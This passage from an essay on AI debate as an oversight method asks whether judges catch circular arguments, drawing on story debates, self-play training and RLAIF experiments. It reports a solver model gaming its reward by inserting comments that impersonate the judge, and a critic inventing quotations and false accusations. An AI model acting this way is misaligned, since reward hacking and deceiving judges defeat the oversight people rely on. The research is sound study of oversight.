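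The other remaining problem was arguments with a flaw that neither side could find. Barnes once played both debaters on a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go farther. She was confident that this was wrong, because without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the bad step.

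### Debates about short stories

Later researchers mostly used reading comprehension, which let them give the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, many of them competitive debaters, argued about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. One side defended the right answer to a question and the other defended a plausible wrong one. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, in which one person argued for an answer that was right half the time.

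The same experiment included debates between two copies of GPT-4, in which 35% of the quoted material had already appeared, compared with 3% when people debated. Judges also rated GPT-4 lower for engaging with its opponent, at 1.6 on a five-point scale against 2.5 for people. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 84% of human debates, but this difference could be due to chance, so we can't tell whether the repetition misled anyone.

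Michael and colleagues also classified the errors in every debate that ended with a wrong verdict. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates, and a debate could have several errors. The judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in nine debates. The honest debater failed to use important evidence in eleven and didn't respond to the other side in five. The classification has no category for circular or unsupported reasoning. If an honest debater exposed a circular argument and the judge ignored it, the debate would probably be counted as one where the judge overlooked a clear argument, and we couldn't distinguish it from a debate in which the judge missed a quotation.

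Consultants quoted the story more than debaters did. Michael and colleagues suspect that a consultant's unsupported claim carries little weight, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it. Alice's circular argument might therefore succeed if Bob overlooks it or runs out of room to mention it, because his silence may make her claims more believable.

Judges in these debates usually decided against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. They might come to treat circular arguments the same way, but they would first have to recognise them. A circular argument might contain no lie for judges to catch, since every statement in it may be plausible and some may be true.

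### Do better debaters argue in circles?

*Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan, Dan Valentine, John Hughes and others in which judges became more accurate as language models got better at winning debates about stories. If circular arguments were an effective way to win, we would expect debaters to use more of them as they improved, and judges to become less accurate. Accuracy did fall under consultancy as the consultants improved, but the AI judge in that comparison believed the consultant around 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it might have with a better judge.

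The follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a judge with better-calibrated confidence and debaters trained against copies of themselves. Debate was again the only method in which stronger debaters clearly made verdicts more accurate.

These results are evidence against the idea that the debaters mainly learned to argue in circles. Dishonest debaters may still have learned to make some circular arguments. Accuracy depends on both sides, so if training helps the honest side find good evidence more than it helps the dishonest side hide circularity, accuracy rises even if circular arguments become more common.

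The debate format also affects whether a debater can challenge a circular argument. In an earlier training experiment, described in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote an argument without seeing the other's, so neither could have pointed out circularity in the other's argument. Training the debaters and the judge together raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% on questions it hadn't trained on, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

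### Why a quotation can end an argument

In all these story debates, the debaters could quote the text, and the judge could rely on the quotations without trusting either side. In the Anthropic experiment, a program compared each quotation with the story and labelled it verified or unverified. Even a harmless copying mistake could make a quotation unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified ones.

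Suppose the question is why a ship's captain in a story turned back. Alice says he feared a mutiny because the crew was restless. When Bob asks how she knows the crew was restless, she says the captain wouldn't have feared a mutiny otherwise. Bob can ask for a line from the story. If Alice quotes a sailor threatening the captain, she has evidence of unrest that doesn't depend on her claim about the captain's fear. If she has no such line, rewording her claims won't produce one, and Bob may be able to quote the passage where the captain reads a storm warning. The quotation serves the same purpose as the log in the patch example.

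This takes very little text. Michael and colleagues' human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, or roughly 970 characters.

However, a verified quotation shows only which words the story contains. Alice might quote "the captain smiled" and explain that he was hiding his fear. If her only reason for reading the smile that way is that she thinks he was afraid, her interpretation begs the question even though the quotation is genuine. Similarly, a manual that calls the test suite reliable shows only what its author wrote, and the judge still needs a reason to believe the author.

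Questions about physics, policy or an untested program usually have no agreed text, so the debaters have to find a principle or observation that the judge already accepts. The iceberg debates show how hard that is when the judge doesn't know the relevant concepts. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers at DeepMind also tried debate on questions without a source text, with a weaker language model as judge, and found no benefit.

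The story debaters had quotations and also knew things that the judge didn't, so either could explain the difference. Their judges may have improved because they read the best lines of the story, even if the arguments around them were poor. Researchers could separate the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments by showing some judges only the quotations from a debate and others the full transcript.

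### Real-world claims with nothing to quote

Debate can help people even when neither side can end a dispute by quoting a hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes debates of this sort about subjects such as supersonic aircraft. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Before the debate, about half of the human judges held a false belief about the general topic, and judges were right 41.3% of the time. After it, they were right 57.6% of the time. People who instead questioned a single consultant did slightly worse afterwards than before.

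Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) likewise found that debate beat consultancy only for judges above a certain ability level. A judge below that level would presumably also struggle to follow an objection about how two claims depend on each other.

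In the supersonic aircraft debates, every argument had to fit a general position on the topic, so that the two debaters couldn't drift towards the same view in different words. This rule left room for circular arguments, because each side's claims had to agree with one another but didn't have to cite anything outside them, and a false story can do that as well as a true one. For example, a debater defending the false position that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed had to argue that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. That debater could easily say that there was no market to regulate because the aircraft never flew, and that we know they never flew because policy never got past research. The researchers don't report whether this happened.

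The judges' improvement suggests that many people can still tell which of two coherent stories is true. They may also have improved because the true story sounds plausible to someone who half remembers seeing such an aircraft. When the researchers asked other judges about a related point that the debate hadn't covered, 58.4% answered correctly, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% after debates and fell by 1.3% after consultancies.

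### When a critic says that a claim has no support

The nearest thing to a recorded case of a judge catching a circular argument comes from a training experiment with mathematics problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which they never updated, judged the debates. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments supply the rewards.

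When first trained without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. The judge accepted unjustified claims and repeated the solver's steps, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver's accuracy eventually fell while its rewards kept rising.

The judge stayed reliable for much longer when the game included a critic. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, and these objections persuaded the judge. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not decline afterward.

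So a judge that lets unsupported claims pass on its own can notice them when an opponent points them out. This is encouraging for Bob, although a skipped step is easier to point out than a circular argument, where every claim has a stated reason.

The judge also believed false objections. When Kenton and colleagues weakened it further by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A critic trained against such a judge could also accuse an honest solver of arguing in a circle. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that model critics in earlier work helped people find flaws but sometimes made flaws up. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, letting the solver reply got the weakened judge to examine the mathematics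 again, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

We can learn only a limited amount about circularity from this experiment. The critic could write at most 50 to 150 words, because without a limit it won almost every debate by writing at length. That is enough to describe a loop of two claims, but perhaps not one spread across a long solution. Also, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solver who reached the right answer by circular reasoning deserved to win, so the judge would have been correct to disregard a sound objection to the reasoning.

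Researchers have also begun to test the newer protocols, in which an estimator could in theory defeat a long loop just by doubting it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, they describe the resulting incentives as misaligned. Trained models may therefore not behave like the players in the proof.

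### What the existing transcripts could still show

Researchers could learn more about circular arguments from existing debates, because Michael and colleagues released their data and their judges stated a probability for each answer after every round. A reader could mark where a debater completes a circular argument and where the opponent objects, then check how the judge's probabilities changed each time. If the probability for the debater's answer rose after the circular argument and fell after the objection, that would be evidence that the argument had persuaded the judge and that the objection had worked.

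The sample would be small. If one debate in twenty contained a loop, the 154 human debates would include about eight, and in some of those nobody would have objected. Loops might also be more common when a debater has little else to say, in which case judges would be less convinced in those rounds even without the loop. Comparing rounds within a debate helps account for differences between judges but doesn't remove this problem.

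Only 24 of the 154 human debates ended with the wrong answer, so circular arguments can have caused a wrong answer in at most 24 of them. This limit applies to those debaters and those questions, and it is little evidence of how a debater would argue after far more practice.

A direct test would need dishonest debaters who are good at arguing in circles. Researchers could reward one group for winning with circular arguments and have another group make the same claims without giving reasons. They could then pair each group with opponents who can object and opponents who can't, and compare how often the judge accepts the false answer.

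### Debaters with little reason to find a loop

Most of the debaters in these trials had not trained to deceive a judge. When GPT-4 acted as a dishonest consultant for Michael and colleagues, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it was honest, apparently because its lies were easy to detect. Human consultants fooled their judges in 40% of dishonest cases. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their human debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. Training can produce such strategies, as it did with the solver that impersonated the judge. Kenton and colleagues don't list circular argument among their models' habits, but they say they don't fully understand which habits the models learned.

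The debates were also short. Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words, and human debates ended after 2.7 rounds on average. The debates about supersonic aircraft and similar subjects had at most 600 words. Debates of this length can easily contain a loop of two claims, but theorists worry about loops that run through many claims and rounds.

Finally, experimenters choose questions with known answers because they need to score the verdicts. For the story questions, they kept only those on which every reader with unlimited time had agreed. The honest debater therefore nearly always has good evidence available, and the judge can reject a circular argument by preferring the better case, without noticing that it is circular. Some model judges can also reject it because they can answer the question correctly without the debate, as GPT-5.2 did in 85% of cases. A judge has neither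 advantage when the suite is new, nobody has tested it, and Alice's circular argument is the only one offered. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) instead used subjective questions to which neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer, so it could measure which arguments persuaded the judge, but not whether the judge was right to be persuaded.
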